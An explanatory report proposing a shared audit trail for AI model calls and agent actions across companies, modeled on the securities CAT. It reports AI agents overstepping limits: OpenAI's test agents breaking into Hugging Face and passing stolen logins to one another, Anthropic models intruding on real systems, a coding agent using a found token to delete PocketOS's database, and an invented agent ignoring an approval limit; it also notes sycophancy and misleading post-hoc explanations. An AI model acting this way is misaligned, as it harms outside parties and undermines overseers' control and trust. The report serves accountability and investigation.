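OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July, according to a later OpenAI technical report. An alert in OpenAI's research systems had led staff to an account at another company, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1", where the agents had been storing files, including login details for Hugging Face. When OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

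| Company | Part in the events | Records it held | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Built and ran the agents | The agents' instructions, reasoning and outputs | Hugging Face's view of the break-in |
| Hugging Face | Target | More than 17,000 actions inside its systems | The model and the company running it |
| Organization 1 | Stored the agents' files | Presumably, logs of one user's account | Who was really using the account |
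| Modal | Hosted an application the agents used as a relay | Presumably, traffic to and from that application | Where the traffic had started |

The match depended on luck. Nobody had designed the logins, the server name or the storage account to link records, and a more careful intruder would have changed them. Even with these clues and two cooperative companies, the match came a week after the break-in ended. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem a "broken attribution chain", in which each organization logs its own side of an event but nobody can join the logs.

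A more everyday accident happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's main database in nine seconds. The company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent came from Cursor, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and was supposed to be working in a test environment. The agent ran into a login problem, found an access token (a password for software) in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the cloud host.

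Railway received a deletion request with a valid token. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that the company's system treated the request like one from any other script. Cursor and Anthropic presumably had the agent's instructions and the model's responses, but neither seems to have published them.

The records would have been easy to join in this case, because the deletion request named the volume. The public still doesn't know why the agent deleted it. Crane published a "confession" that the agent wrote when he asked for an explanation, but a model can give a plausible explanation of its behavior that isn't the real one. The reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that even such reasoning may not reflect how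 a model reached its decision.

Public incident databases add little. The entry in the AI Incident Database collects press reports. The summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is AI-generated. It lists "significant data loss", although Abdelwahab wrote that Railway had recovered all the data.

### Calls, actions and configurations

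A shared record would have to cover model calls, agent actions and configurations. A model call is one request to an AI model and the response it returns. An agent action is a step the system takes outside the model, such as sending a message or making a payment. The configuration is the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and settings in effect at the time.

Ezell and colleagues list 18 kinds of information that could help explain an incident, from the user's prompt to the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it. Collecting all of this for every task would be excessive. A shared record needs at least enough to show what happened, in what order, and which company has the details.

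| Record | Minimum fields |
|---|---|
| Every record | Reporting company, time, and the record's own ID |
| Model call | Task ID, the step that prompted the call, deployer, provider, exact model version, configuration ID, whether the model answered, and where to find the full text |
| Agent action | Task ID, the step that prompted the action, kind of action, tool, target, important details such as an amount, credential used, any human approval, receiving company, its receipt number, and outcome |
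| Configuration | Model version, instructions, tools and their versions, permissions, safety filters, settings that affect randomness, and when the configuration started and stopped applying |

The provider is the company that supplies the model, and the deployer is the company that uses it in a product. A deployer would report a configuration once and then refer to it by its ID until the configuration changed.

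Several recent proposals have similar fields. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents, sorts actions into tool calls, delegations, messages and payments. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that incident reports should distinguish among a broken tool, a wrong choice of tool, wrong inputs and a wrong sequence of steps. To make those distinctions, investigators need the action's details and outcome as well as the tool's name. The field for human approval would help with one scenario in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), in which a coding agent deletes a database and investigators must find out whether anyone approved the deletion.

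The configuration may be the easiest of the three to overlook. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while running without the safeguards in its public products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, it found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A record that named only the model would therefore have been badly misleading. At PocketOS, a configuration record would have shown that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands but that the token it found could delete anything in the account.

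The minimum leaves out prompts, responses and reasoning. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs, give them to investigators on request, and include redacted versions in ordinary incident reports. This is sensible, but it only works if the logs still exist. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of all storage. An investigator who started two months after an event might identify the relevant model call but find that the provider had deleted the text.

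### The CAT's parts and their AI counterparts

| Part of the CAT | AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | A model call, or an action that affects something outside the company | No agreed list of steps |
| Order ID and routed order ID | A task ID, plus a step ID at each handover | Any company in the chain can drop them |
| Customer code (CCID) | Codes for the user, the deployer and the agent | No common number to build them from |
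| Clock limits | Start and finish times from synchronized clocks | An action may take effect days after the request |
| Error correction | Notices to both companies when their reports don't match | Both ends have to report |

Stock orders go through a limited set of steps, but an agent may read hundreds of files and try dozens of commands to finish one task. Limiting reports to model calls and actions with outside effects would keep the number of reports manageable but omit some important steps. At PocketOS, the reports would show the deletion but not that the agent found the token in a local file. Investigators would have to get that information from Cursor or PocketOS.

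A single task ID that every company passes along resembles the shared order number that brokers resisted because they would have had to rebuild their systems. AI companies are still building their systems, so a common ID should be cheaper to introduce now than in ten years.

The customer code is harder to copy because it relies on different brokers having the same Social Security number for a customer. People often open AI accounts with only an email address, and may use different addresses at different providers. An investigator also needs to distinguish between the person who gave the instruction, the company that deployed the agent and the agent itself.

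*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and other researchers, proposed identifiers for agents and activity logs that both the deployer and the companies supplying its tools could keep. A website could refuse to serve an agent without an identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), also by Chan and colleagues, proposed giving an ID to each running instance of a system, such as one chat session, and attaching information about that instance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) set out shared systems for linking agents' actions to the people or companies responsible. A code identifying the deployer would be the best place to start, since deployers usually have a contract with the provider and are far fewer than users.

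Accurate clocks would matter less than they do in stock trading. If each report names the step that prompted it, investigators can put one task's steps in order even when the clocks disagree. They would still need accurate times when two separate tasks changed the same thing, such as a hotel booking. The CAT's 50-millisecond clock tolerance for brokers would probably be enough for that. The record would also need to show both when an action was requested and when it took effect, because the two can be far apart. Railway, for example, now waits 48 hours before permanently deleting data, so an agent's request on Monday could destroy a database on Wednesday.

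Correcting errors depends on having reports from both sides of an interaction. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed. Anthropic's search had also missed a set of transcripts. When it checked them in August, it found a fourth incident, from January, which it reported in a later assessment.

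Transcripts were Anthropic's main evidence, but the tests ran in an environment that belonged to a partner company, Irregular. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Congressman Casar (2026) asked whether anyone had collected network logs from that environment and who was responsible for reviewing them. Automatic reports of outgoing connections, compared with the transcripts, might have exposed the problem months earlier, whether or not the victims noticed anything.

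### The standards that already exist

Software companies have traced requests across their own systems for years. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes a standard, Trace Context, for passing two numbers along with a request. One identifies the whole task and stays the same, and the other identifies the latest step and changes at each handover. They work much like the task ID and step ID above.

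Engineers mostly use these traces to find slow or broken software, and many companies save money by keeping only a sample. A sample is enough to find a fault that occurs thousands of times a day, but a company that kept one trace in a hundred would have a 99 percent chance of losing the trace of its agent deleting a database. The standard also lets a company discard an incoming task ID and start a new one, which some do for security.

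OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many companies use to collect such traces, has been writing conventions for AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes how to record a model call. (A span is the record of one step.) Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* does the same for agents. Both documents are labelled "Development", meaning the format may still change. Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

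Changes to OpenTelemetry's format can break links between companies' records. One version renamed the field for the model's provider, according to the database company Greptime (2026). Existing software keeps using the older format by default. Two companies could therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but put the provider's name in different fields. A translation program could fix that problem, but someone would have to maintain it through every new version.

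Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to data and services. The protocol's developers (2026) released a major revision on 28 July and said that its main software kits were getting almost half a billion downloads a month. Those downloads show that the protocol is popular, but not whether its users have turned on tracing.

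The new version of the Model Context Protocol makes traces easier to join by standardizing the names of the fields that carry Trace Context. Its developers say a trace can now start in an application, follow a request to a tool, and continue to whatever the tool calls next. They describe the naming as a convention for companies that pass trace information along, in a document listed as final. A company can still follow the protocol without passing any.

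Other changes could make investigations harder. The revision removed the session ID that grouped a client's requests, so investigators will depend more on the optional trace fields. It also began phasing out MCP's own logging feature and recommends OpenTelemetry instead. Each request now includes the name and version of the application that sent it, but these do not identify the user, the deployer or the particular agent.

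Agents can also hand work to other agents through protocols such as Agent2Agent (A2A). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every A2A server log who called it, which larger task the request belonged to, which step came before, what permissions the caller had and how the task ended. These fields cover nearly everything an investigator would need to know about a handover. But this is a textbook's advice, and a company that followed it could still keep its logs private.

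The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has posted several draft proposals for agent logs, though anyone can submit a draft. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, define a cross-vendor format for messages, tool calls, reasoning and system events. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* would pass information for auditors along a chain of agents. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, lists mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the action's type and outcome, and a trust level. Sharif wrote in the first posted version that no standard existed for how agents should log their activities, and that still seems to be true. Sharif's latest version will expire in February 2027 unless someone renews it.

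Researchers have mostly shown that logging is possible within one organization. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a small program that does this logging with modest overhead. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that a common event format would let investigators use traces from different systems. None of these proposals is modeled on the CAT, and no other published proposal appears to be.

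### One payment, seven reports

In an invented example, a company called Fir runs an agent that pays bills for small businesses. A customer uploads an invoice for $480, and the agent pays $4,800. The agent used a model from Juniper to read the invoice, a model from Hazel to decide what to do, and a payment company called Linden to send the money.

All seven reports carry the same task ID, T-88.

| Time (a.m.) | Reporting company | Report | Step ID | Prompted by | Details |
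|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00.00 | Fir | Task started | F-1 | | Customer C-12, configuration K-7 |
| 9:00:00.20 | Fir | Model call to Juniper | F-2 | F-1 | Read the invoice |
| 9:00:00.23 | Juniper | Model call from Fir | J-1 | F-2 | Juniper Reader 3.1 |
| 9:00:02.10 | Fir | Model call to Hazel | F-3 | F-2 | Decide what to do |
| 9:00:02.13 | Hazel | Model call from Fir | H-1 | F-3 | Hazel 5, build 22 |
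| 9:00:05.40 | Fir | Payment request to Linden | F-4 | F-3 | $4,800, no human approval |
| 9:00:05.45 | Linden | Payment from Fir | L-1 | F-4 | $4,800 paid |

Each receiving company copies the step ID that Fir sent. Juniper's report contains F-2, Hazel's F-3 and Linden's F-4, so the three handovers match. The "Prompted by" column also connects Fir's own steps. An investigator could start with Linden's payment and work back through Hazel's and Juniper's models to the customer's request.

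The reports don't show where the extra zero came from, but they narrow the search to two model responses. The investigator asks for the text of both and compares the amounts:

- If Juniper's response gives $4,800, its model misread the invoice.
- If Juniper's response gives $480 and Hazel's asks for a payment of $4,800, Hazel's model changed the amount.
- If both responses give $480, the fault is probably in Fir's own software.

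Configuration K-7 shows a second problem. Fir had told the agent to get the customer's approval for any payment above $500, but Linden's settings allowed the agent to spend up to $10,000. The $500 limit existed only in the agent's instructions, so nothing stopped the payment when the agent ignored the limit.

Fir could have worked out most of this from its own log, because it sent every request and received every response. The other companies' reports let an investigator check that Fir's account is complete, and Juniper and Hazel know exactly which versions of their models they ran. A shared record might not be worth much for a product this simple, but it becomes more useful when Fir hands part of the task to another company's agent, which uses tools that Fir never sees.

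### When a company drops the identifier

Now suppose Linden's software ignores F-4 and records the payment only under its own number, L-1. This can easily happen. tianpan.co's *The Audit Trail Mismatch* (2026), a software engineer's blog post, describes a request that passes from a user to an agent, a tool and an email provider. Each has its own log with its own IDs, and the software that connects the tool to the email provider does not pass IDs on, so people have to match the records by user and approximate time, and sometimes pick the wrong ones.

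How well this works depends on what else the records contain. If Linden handles 500 payments a second and investigators search a period of 0.2 seconds, they will find about 100 payments. If one payment in 1,000 is for exactly $4,800, they should expect few false matches:

expected wrong matches = 500 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1

They would usually find the right payment. But if the agent had looked up a popular web page instead, they would have no unusual amount to search for.

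Many of these cases have a simple fix. Linden normally sends back a receipt with its own payment number, L-1, and Fir could add that number to its report. The two records would then match even though Linden had discarded Fir's ID. The minimum fields include the receipt number for this reason. The fix does not work if the receiving company sends no receipt, or if Fir never reports the payment.

### When the model changes or gives a different answer

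Providers often update a model without changing the name that customers use. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version was excessively flattering. A deployer who logged only "GPT-4o" could not have told whether a conversation that week used the old version or the new one. The provider has to report the exact version because the deployer may not know it.

A version number would still not reflect every change. In May 2025 someone modified the instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot, and it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The configuration record would need to show when the instructions changed. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to log changes to training data, training methods and the software around the model. These logs might narrow down the causes of a fault but would not always identify a single one. OpenAI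 suspected that GPT-4o had become sycophantic because of a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

Even with the exact version and configuration, running the model again may produce a different answer. Models usually generate text partly at random, and a web page or database that the agent used may have changed since. The model may also be unavailable. OpenAI, for example, deactivated and encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face incident and restricted researchers' access to it.

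The original output is therefore much better evidence of what happened than a repeat. Repeats are useful for estimating how often a fault occurs. If a model makes a particular mistake with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A mistake that happens once in 1,000 tries has only a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 repeats. If Hazel ran Fir's request 1,000 times and always got $480, that would not prove that its model had answered correctly the first time.

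### Sub-agents

An agent can start other agents to handle parts of a task, much as a broker splits a large order into smaller ones. The CAT records which order each smaller one came from, and the same method would work for agents if every new agent's first report identified the step that created it.

The difficulty grows when the agents belong to different companies. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes chains that cross four or five organizational boundaries, which no single organization can reconstruct or check. Its open research problems include determining the minimum information each company should keep. A shared record could reduce the difficulty, because each company would need to report only its own steps and its immediate neighbors in the chain. Investigators could then assemble the full chain from those reports.

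Matching IDs would not settle every dispute. Suppose Fir's agent asks another company's agent to find a cheaper supplier, and the second agent signs a one-year contract. Fir reports that it asked for a search, while the other company reports that Fir authorized a purchase. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) points out that neither company's own log can resolve such a conflict. The shared record would at least show that the accounts differed before either company had a reason to change its story. Investigators would need the original message and the permissions that came with it to decide which account is correct.

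Agents can also influence one another without a formal handover. OpenAI's agents left notes for each other in a shared software service, and one posted 14 Hugging Face logins there for others to use. The agents that later read the notes were working on separate tasks, so no parent ID connected them. To capture this kind of influence, a record would have to include what agents read from and write to shared storage. That would add an enormous number of events, most of them trivial.

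### Models that no provider can see

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy privately. No provider sees the calls made to these copies. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen logins and other sensitive material inside the company.

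A legitimate business that runs an open-weight model could report its own calls as both provider and deployer, but nobody could check them against a second report. A criminal running such a model would not report at all. At first, Hugging Face could not tell whether its intruder was using an open-weight model or a commercial one with its safeguards removed. If the intruder had been running a private copy of an open-weight model, no provider would have had a matching log, and the investigation might have ended there.

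The CAT has a similar gap for orders from foreign firms, but those orders still have to go through a broker or another exchange member to reach a US exchange. An agent, however, can send a request directly to almost any website. The company that receives the request may be the only one able to report it, and like Railway, it may see only a valid token.

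## Volume, confidentiality and alternatives to one central database

A record of businesses' calls to Google's and OpenAI's models would probably be much smaller than the CAT if it left out the text of prompts and responses. Even the text would be fairly cheap to store, but much of it is confidential. This is a harder problem than storage, and a reason to look for designs that leave the records with the companies that made them.

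### Estimating the volume

AI companies rarely publish how many calls they handle. They publish tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In October 2026 Google was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its APIs, the connections that let other companies' software use its models, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. OpenAI (2026) gave a figure of more than 15 billion a minute for its own APIs in March. Together that makes about 47 billion:

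47 billion × 525,600 minutes = 24.7 quadrillion tokens a year

A quadrillion is a thousand trillion. To estimate the number of calls from the number of tokens, we need the length of a typical call. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from more than 60 providers. The average request in late 2025 used about 5,400 tokens, including both prompt and response.

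24.7 quadrillion ÷ 5,400 = 4.6 trillion calls a year

Each call would produce at least two reports, one from the deployer and one from the provider. If agents also took one action with outside effects for every two calls, and the companies on both sides reported each action, the average would rise to three reports per call, or about 14 trillion a year.

The size of a report depends on its fields. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) describes a platform that records about ten facts for each request, including the model, the user, the time and the number of tokens. A shared record would also need task IDs, configuration IDs and details of actions, so 500 bytes per report seems a reasonable estimate. For the full text of English, a common approximation is four bytes per token.

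The table compares two estimates with the CAT. The costs use the CAT's 2024 average of $1.39 per million events. "Metadata" means everything except the text.

| | Short calls | Long calls | CAT in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per call | 5,400 | 154,000 | |
| Model calls a year | 4.6 trillion | 160 billion | |
| Reports or events a year | 14 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 154 trillion |
| Metadata a year | 7 petabytes | 0.24 petabytes | |
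| Full text a year | 99 petabytes | 99 petabytes | |
| Annual cost, without the text | $19 million | $0.7 million | $214 million |

A petabyte is a million gigabytes. The cost figures are rough because the CAT's average includes staff and other expenses that do not shrink with the amount of data, so a smaller system would probably cost more per report. The figures also leave out what companies would spend preparing their reports.

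### The assumption that matters most

The length of a call affects the result most. The figure of 154,000 tokens comes from records of developers' work with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. *TraceLab* (2026) collected the records, and *TokTier* (2026) gives the totals. In 4,265 sessions, the agents of 43 developers made 357,161 model calls with 54.9 billion tokens of input. The calls are long because an agent usually resends the whole history of the task to the model at every step.

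| Assumption | Range | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a call | 154,000 to 5,400 tokens | 0.5 to 14 trillion |
| Coverage | Two companies' APIs, or all products and providers | 14 to 110 trillion |
| Growth | None, or another year like the last one | 14 to 63 trillion |
| Reports per call | 2 to 4.4 | 9 to 20 trillion |

Forty-three developers are a small sample, and coding takes unusually long prompts, so the true average is probably well below 154,000. But it has probably risen since the OpenRouter study. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on data from the monitoring company's customers, found that tokens per request had more than doubled in a year for the median customer.

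As calls get longer, the number of tokens grows faster than the number of calls. Google's API traffic rose from 7 billion tokens a minute to nearly 32 billion in a year. If the average call doubled in length that year, the number of calls grew only 2.3-fold.

The range for coverage is partly guesswork. In May 2026 Google's chief executive put the company's total at more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, nearly four times its API traffic (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). The higher figure in the table assumes the same ratio for OpenAI, then doubles the result to cover every other provider. That would bring the record close to the size of the CAT. If consumers' requests are short, the record could be much larger, with nearly 600 trillion reports at an average of 1,000 tokens a call.

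OpenAI's figure is also out of date. Pichai (2026) told investors on the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google's API traffic was 16 billion tokens a minute in the spring. It had doubled by October. If OpenAI's traffic grew as quickly, the two companies' total would be about a third higher than the estimate.

API figures leave out AI companies' internal use of their own models, which is the kind of use that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Including internal use might not add much volume. In May, Google's internal developer tools used more than 3 trillion tokens a day, or about 2 billion a minute, while its APIs handled 19 billion a minute.

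Anyone planning such a system should still leave plenty of room for growth, as the SEC's low forecast for the CAT showed.

Storing the full text would not be very expensive either. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping 99 petabytes for a year would cost about $24 million. OpenAI was earning that much every nine hours in March. Much of the text is also repetition. About 96 percent of the input tokens in TraceLab's records repeated earlier parts of the same task, so storing only the new text would reduce those records to about a twentieth of their size. The estimate leaves out images, audio and video, which would take far more space.

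### Why the text is the harder problem

Each field in a broker's report has a fixed meaning, so the SEC could keep customers' names out of the CAT by dropping the name field. Confidential details in a prompt cannot be removed this way because they are not in separate fields. A person might describe an illness, a dispute with an employer and a plan for a new product in the same paragraph.

In 2023 Samsung banned ChatGPT and similar tools on its devices after employees pasted confidential source code into a chatbot. The law may not protect what people type into chatbots as well as they expect. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case.

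Records of agents' activity can be more dangerous than records of people's chats because agents handle passwords that still work. A full record of the PocketOS accident would probably have included the token that let the agent delete the company's data. A central database of agents' prompts and tool results would collect such tokens from thousands of companies, and a thief could use them until the companies replaced them.

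Software can remove names and passwords from text, but it misses some. If a set of prompts contains 10 million names and the software finds 99 percent of them, 100,000 remain. People can also identify themselves without giving a name. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million web searches by more than 650,000 users, with a number in place of each user's name. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches for local businesses and people with her surname.

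### What happened when a court made OpenAI keep its logs

A much larger dispute about chat records later arose from a lawsuit The New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might delete their chats, destroying the evidence.

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had normally erased a chat within 30 days after a user deleted it. The order overrode this practice for users of the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and for many API customers. It covered even chats that had nothing to do with the news. Some users asked to join the case so they could object, but Wang refused.

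OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order on 26 June. The two sides later agreed to end the order, and Wang approved the agreement on 9 October. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats had ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months. The company still had to keep the chats it had already saved, as well as new ones from accounts the publishers had identified.

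The publishers also wanted to read chats. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give them a random sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so they were not the ones the May order had saved.

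The episode shows that a large provider can start keeping everything at short notice. No leak of the preserved chats appears to be publicly known, and OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could see them. But the order made OpenAI break a promise to millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit. OpenAI's largest customers were mostly unaffected, because the order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and customers with zero-retention agreements.

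A permanent rule would at least let people know in advance what companies would keep. It would also create a collection that people such as prosecutors, divorce lawyers and business rivals would want to search. A law could limit use of the text to accident investigations, as the CAT's rules limit its data to regulatory use. But the publishers' success in getting 20 million chats suggests that the limit would need to be explicit.

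### Keeping less text

Under a zero-retention agreement, a provider processes a customer's prompts without storing them afterwards. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want this, but the deployer may then hold the only copy. If Fir, the invented bill-paying company, had such an agreement with Hazel, only Fir could show the payment instructions Hazel's model generated for Fir's agent, and Fir would also have the most to gain from changing them.

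Providers are looking for ways to detect misuse without keeping the text. In September 2026 OpenAI announced Private Intelligence, a service that it says can carry out safety reviews without storing content. Such a service could help a provider block a dangerous request, but it would not help an investigator who needed to read the request two months later.

Summaries are another approach. In 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which a model summarizes conversations, groups similar ones, and removes private details before anyone at the company sees the results. Clio drops groups that contain too few people, because a small group might identify somebody. It has helped Anthropic find networks of accounts that were misusing Claude. But because it drops small groups, it leaves out events like a single accident.

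OpenRouter's software categorizes a sample of about 0.25 percent of prompts and responses, drawn only from customers who have agreed to it. That is enough to measure how many people use AI for programming, but if a harmful event involved just one call, the sample would have a 1 in 400 chance of including it.

OpenRouter's metadata is a more useful template for investigators. Aubakirova and colleagues used it to study billions of calls to models from many providers without seeing any text. Each record included when the call took place, which model and provider handled it, and whether the model used a tool. This is good evidence that one format can work across providers, although using one format was easy for OpenRouter because it stands between the customer and the provider and writes every record itself.

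### Fingerprints instead of copies

A company can also prove that a record is unchanged without giving anyone a copy in advance. It uses a hash function, the same kind of formula that turns customers' Social Security numbers into codes for the CAT. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a record of any length into a 32-byte code. Changing $4,800 to $480 in the record produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same code, so the code identifies the record in practice.

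Publishing a fingerprint reveals very little if the company adds a long random number to each record before hashing it, and keeps that number with the record. Without the random number, a short record would have the same weakness as a Social Security number, because an outsider could try every plausible amount and company name until the fingerprint matched.

With trillions of reports, publishing each fingerprint separately would be inconvenient. A Merkle tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle invented in 1979, combines any number of them into one. In the example of the overpaid invoice, Fir made four reports, F-1 to F-4:

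1. Fir hashes each report, which gives four fingerprints.
2. It joins the fingerprints of F-1 and F-2 and hashes the result. It does the same with F-3 and F-4.
3. It joins the two new codes and hashes them again. The final code is the root, a fingerprint of all four reports.

Fir then sends the root to a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. Months later, an investigator asks for F-4, the payment request. Fir supplies the report and its random number, along with the fingerprint of F-3 and the combined code for F-1 and F-2, but the investigator never sees those three reports. The investigator hashes F-4, combines the result with F-3's fingerprint, combines that with the code for F-1 and F-2, and compares the answer with the published root. If Fir has changed anything in F-4, the two will not match.

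Proving one entry among four took two extra codes. Doubling the number of entries adds only one more, because it adds one level to the tree:

codes needed = log₂(number of entries), rounded up

Thirty doublings give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion entries, so the proof for any one of them takes 30 codes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. If all 14 trillion reports in the estimate were in one tree, a proof would need only 44 codes, or about 1,400 bytes.

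The log's operator could still try to remove an old entry or show different logs to different people. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Outsiders who save the log's root from time to time can ask for this proof and compare roots with one another.

### Certificate Transparency

The web has used a system like this for more than ten years. When a browser opens a secure website, the site sends a certificate, a file in which a trusted company vouches for the site's identity. In 2011 someone broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created false ones for Google and other sites. Attackers used the false Google certificate to spy on people, mostly in Iran, and Google had no easy way to learn that it existed.

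Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs built on Merkle trees. A company that issues a certificate submits it to several logs, and each log returns a signed promise to add it, usually within 24 hours. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they did not request. Chrome rejects certificates issued after 30 April 2018 that lack these promises, and Apple introduced a similar rule later that year.

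The logs have revealed serious mistakes. In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com that a Symantec business had issued without permission. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. After Google found more in the logs, Symantec checked again and reported another 164 certificates for existing websites and 2,458 for addresses nobody had registered.

Certificate Transparency also shows what can go wrong with public logs. In 2021 a single bit changed in an entry in a log run by DigiCert, possibly because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The entry no longer matched its fingerprint, and DigiCert had to stop adding certificates to that log. The web kept working because browsers accept several logs. The logs have also revealed the names of some companies' private servers, because those names appear in certificates.

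AI records would differ from certificates in two ways. Certificates are public, so Google could read the logs and recognize its own name. Nobody could spot an unauthorized payment by reading a log of AI fingerprints, so the log would be useful only after someone produced the original record. Browsers also give companies a strong reason to use the certificate logs, since a website without a logged certificate loses most of its visitors. An AI log would need a similar incentive. For example, Linden could refuse an agent's payment request unless it came with a receipt from the log.

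### What fingerprints cannot prove

A fingerprint cannot show that an unlogged event took place. If Fir never records the payment request, its tree contains no trace of it, and all its other proofs still work. Investigators would need another company's record to find the gap, such as Linden's report of the payment. They would have nothing to compare if the payment company kept no records or if the agent changed only Fir's own files.

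Fingerprints also do not make a record true. Fir could write "approved by customer" at the moment of payment, and the log would preserve the false entry. The method only stops Fir from changing the record later. This is still valuable, because companies usually don't know which of their millions of routine records will matter. It would be less valuable if Fir sent its roots to the log only once a week, because Fir would then have several days to rewrite the records of anything that had gone wrong.

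If a company deletes the original record, no one can recover it from the fingerprint. This hinders investigators but helps privacy, because a company can honor a request to delete a chat without changing the public log.

Fingerprints could solve part of the problem that zero-retention agreements create. Hazel could keep a fingerprint of each response instead of the text, and give Fir the random number used to make the fingerprint. If Fir later handed over the response and the number, the investigator could check them against Hazel's fingerprint. Fir could still refuse to hand over the response, but it could no longer pass off an altered version as genuine.

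### Five designs for the same failure

Suppose Fir's agent makes the $4,800 payment on 3 March, and the customer doesn't notice it until 15 May. Juniper and Hazel delete prompts and responses after 30 days. Fir is worried about the cost, so it edits its log to show that the customer approved the payment.

With a central database of metadata, investigators could see all seven reports as soon as the customer complained. Fir's original report would show that nobody had approved the payment, even if Fir had since changed its own log. But the database would not contain the two model responses, so investigators could not tell which model had added the zero. They could find out from a database that included the text, but it would also hold every customer's invoices.

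The second design leaves the records with each company, in a common format, and investigators request them as needed. This is how blue sheets work. Investigators would start with Fir, whose records name Juniper, Hazel and Linden, and then ask the other three. If each company had ten business days to answer, as brokers normally do, the two rounds would take about four weeks. The common format would let investigators combine the records quickly. But investigators might believe Fir's false approval, because no other company's records would contradict it.

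Adding fingerprints would not save any time, but it would expose the change, because the edited report would no longer match the root that Fir published in March.

The fourth design requires companies to preserve evidence only after an incident. US investigators can already tell an online service to keep existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and can extend this once. The approach affects few people, and it would have suited PocketOS, which noticed its missing database almost immediately. It comes too late in Fir's case, because the model providers deleted the text at the beginning of April. It would also fail when companies take months to notice a problem, unless they had kept the records for another reason. Anthropic, for example, did not find the January break-in until August.

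The last design keeps the full text, but only for high-stakes actions. A rule that covered payments above $1,000 would have saved both model responses, which investigators could have read to find the mistake. It would not have saved them if the agent had paid $480 instead of $48. Juniper's model also reads the invoice before anyone knows that a large payment will follow, so companies would have to hold the text of each task until it ended, then delete it if nothing important had happened. The trigger should be the type of action, not how important the task seemed at the start. PocketOS's agent, for example, was doing routine work until it deleted the database.

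| Design | What investigators learn | How soon | Could Fir change its record unnoticed? | What one break-in exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central database of metadata | The steps, but not which model erred | At once | No | Every company's history of calls and actions |
| Records on request | The same steps, with a false approval | About four weeks | Yes | One company's records |
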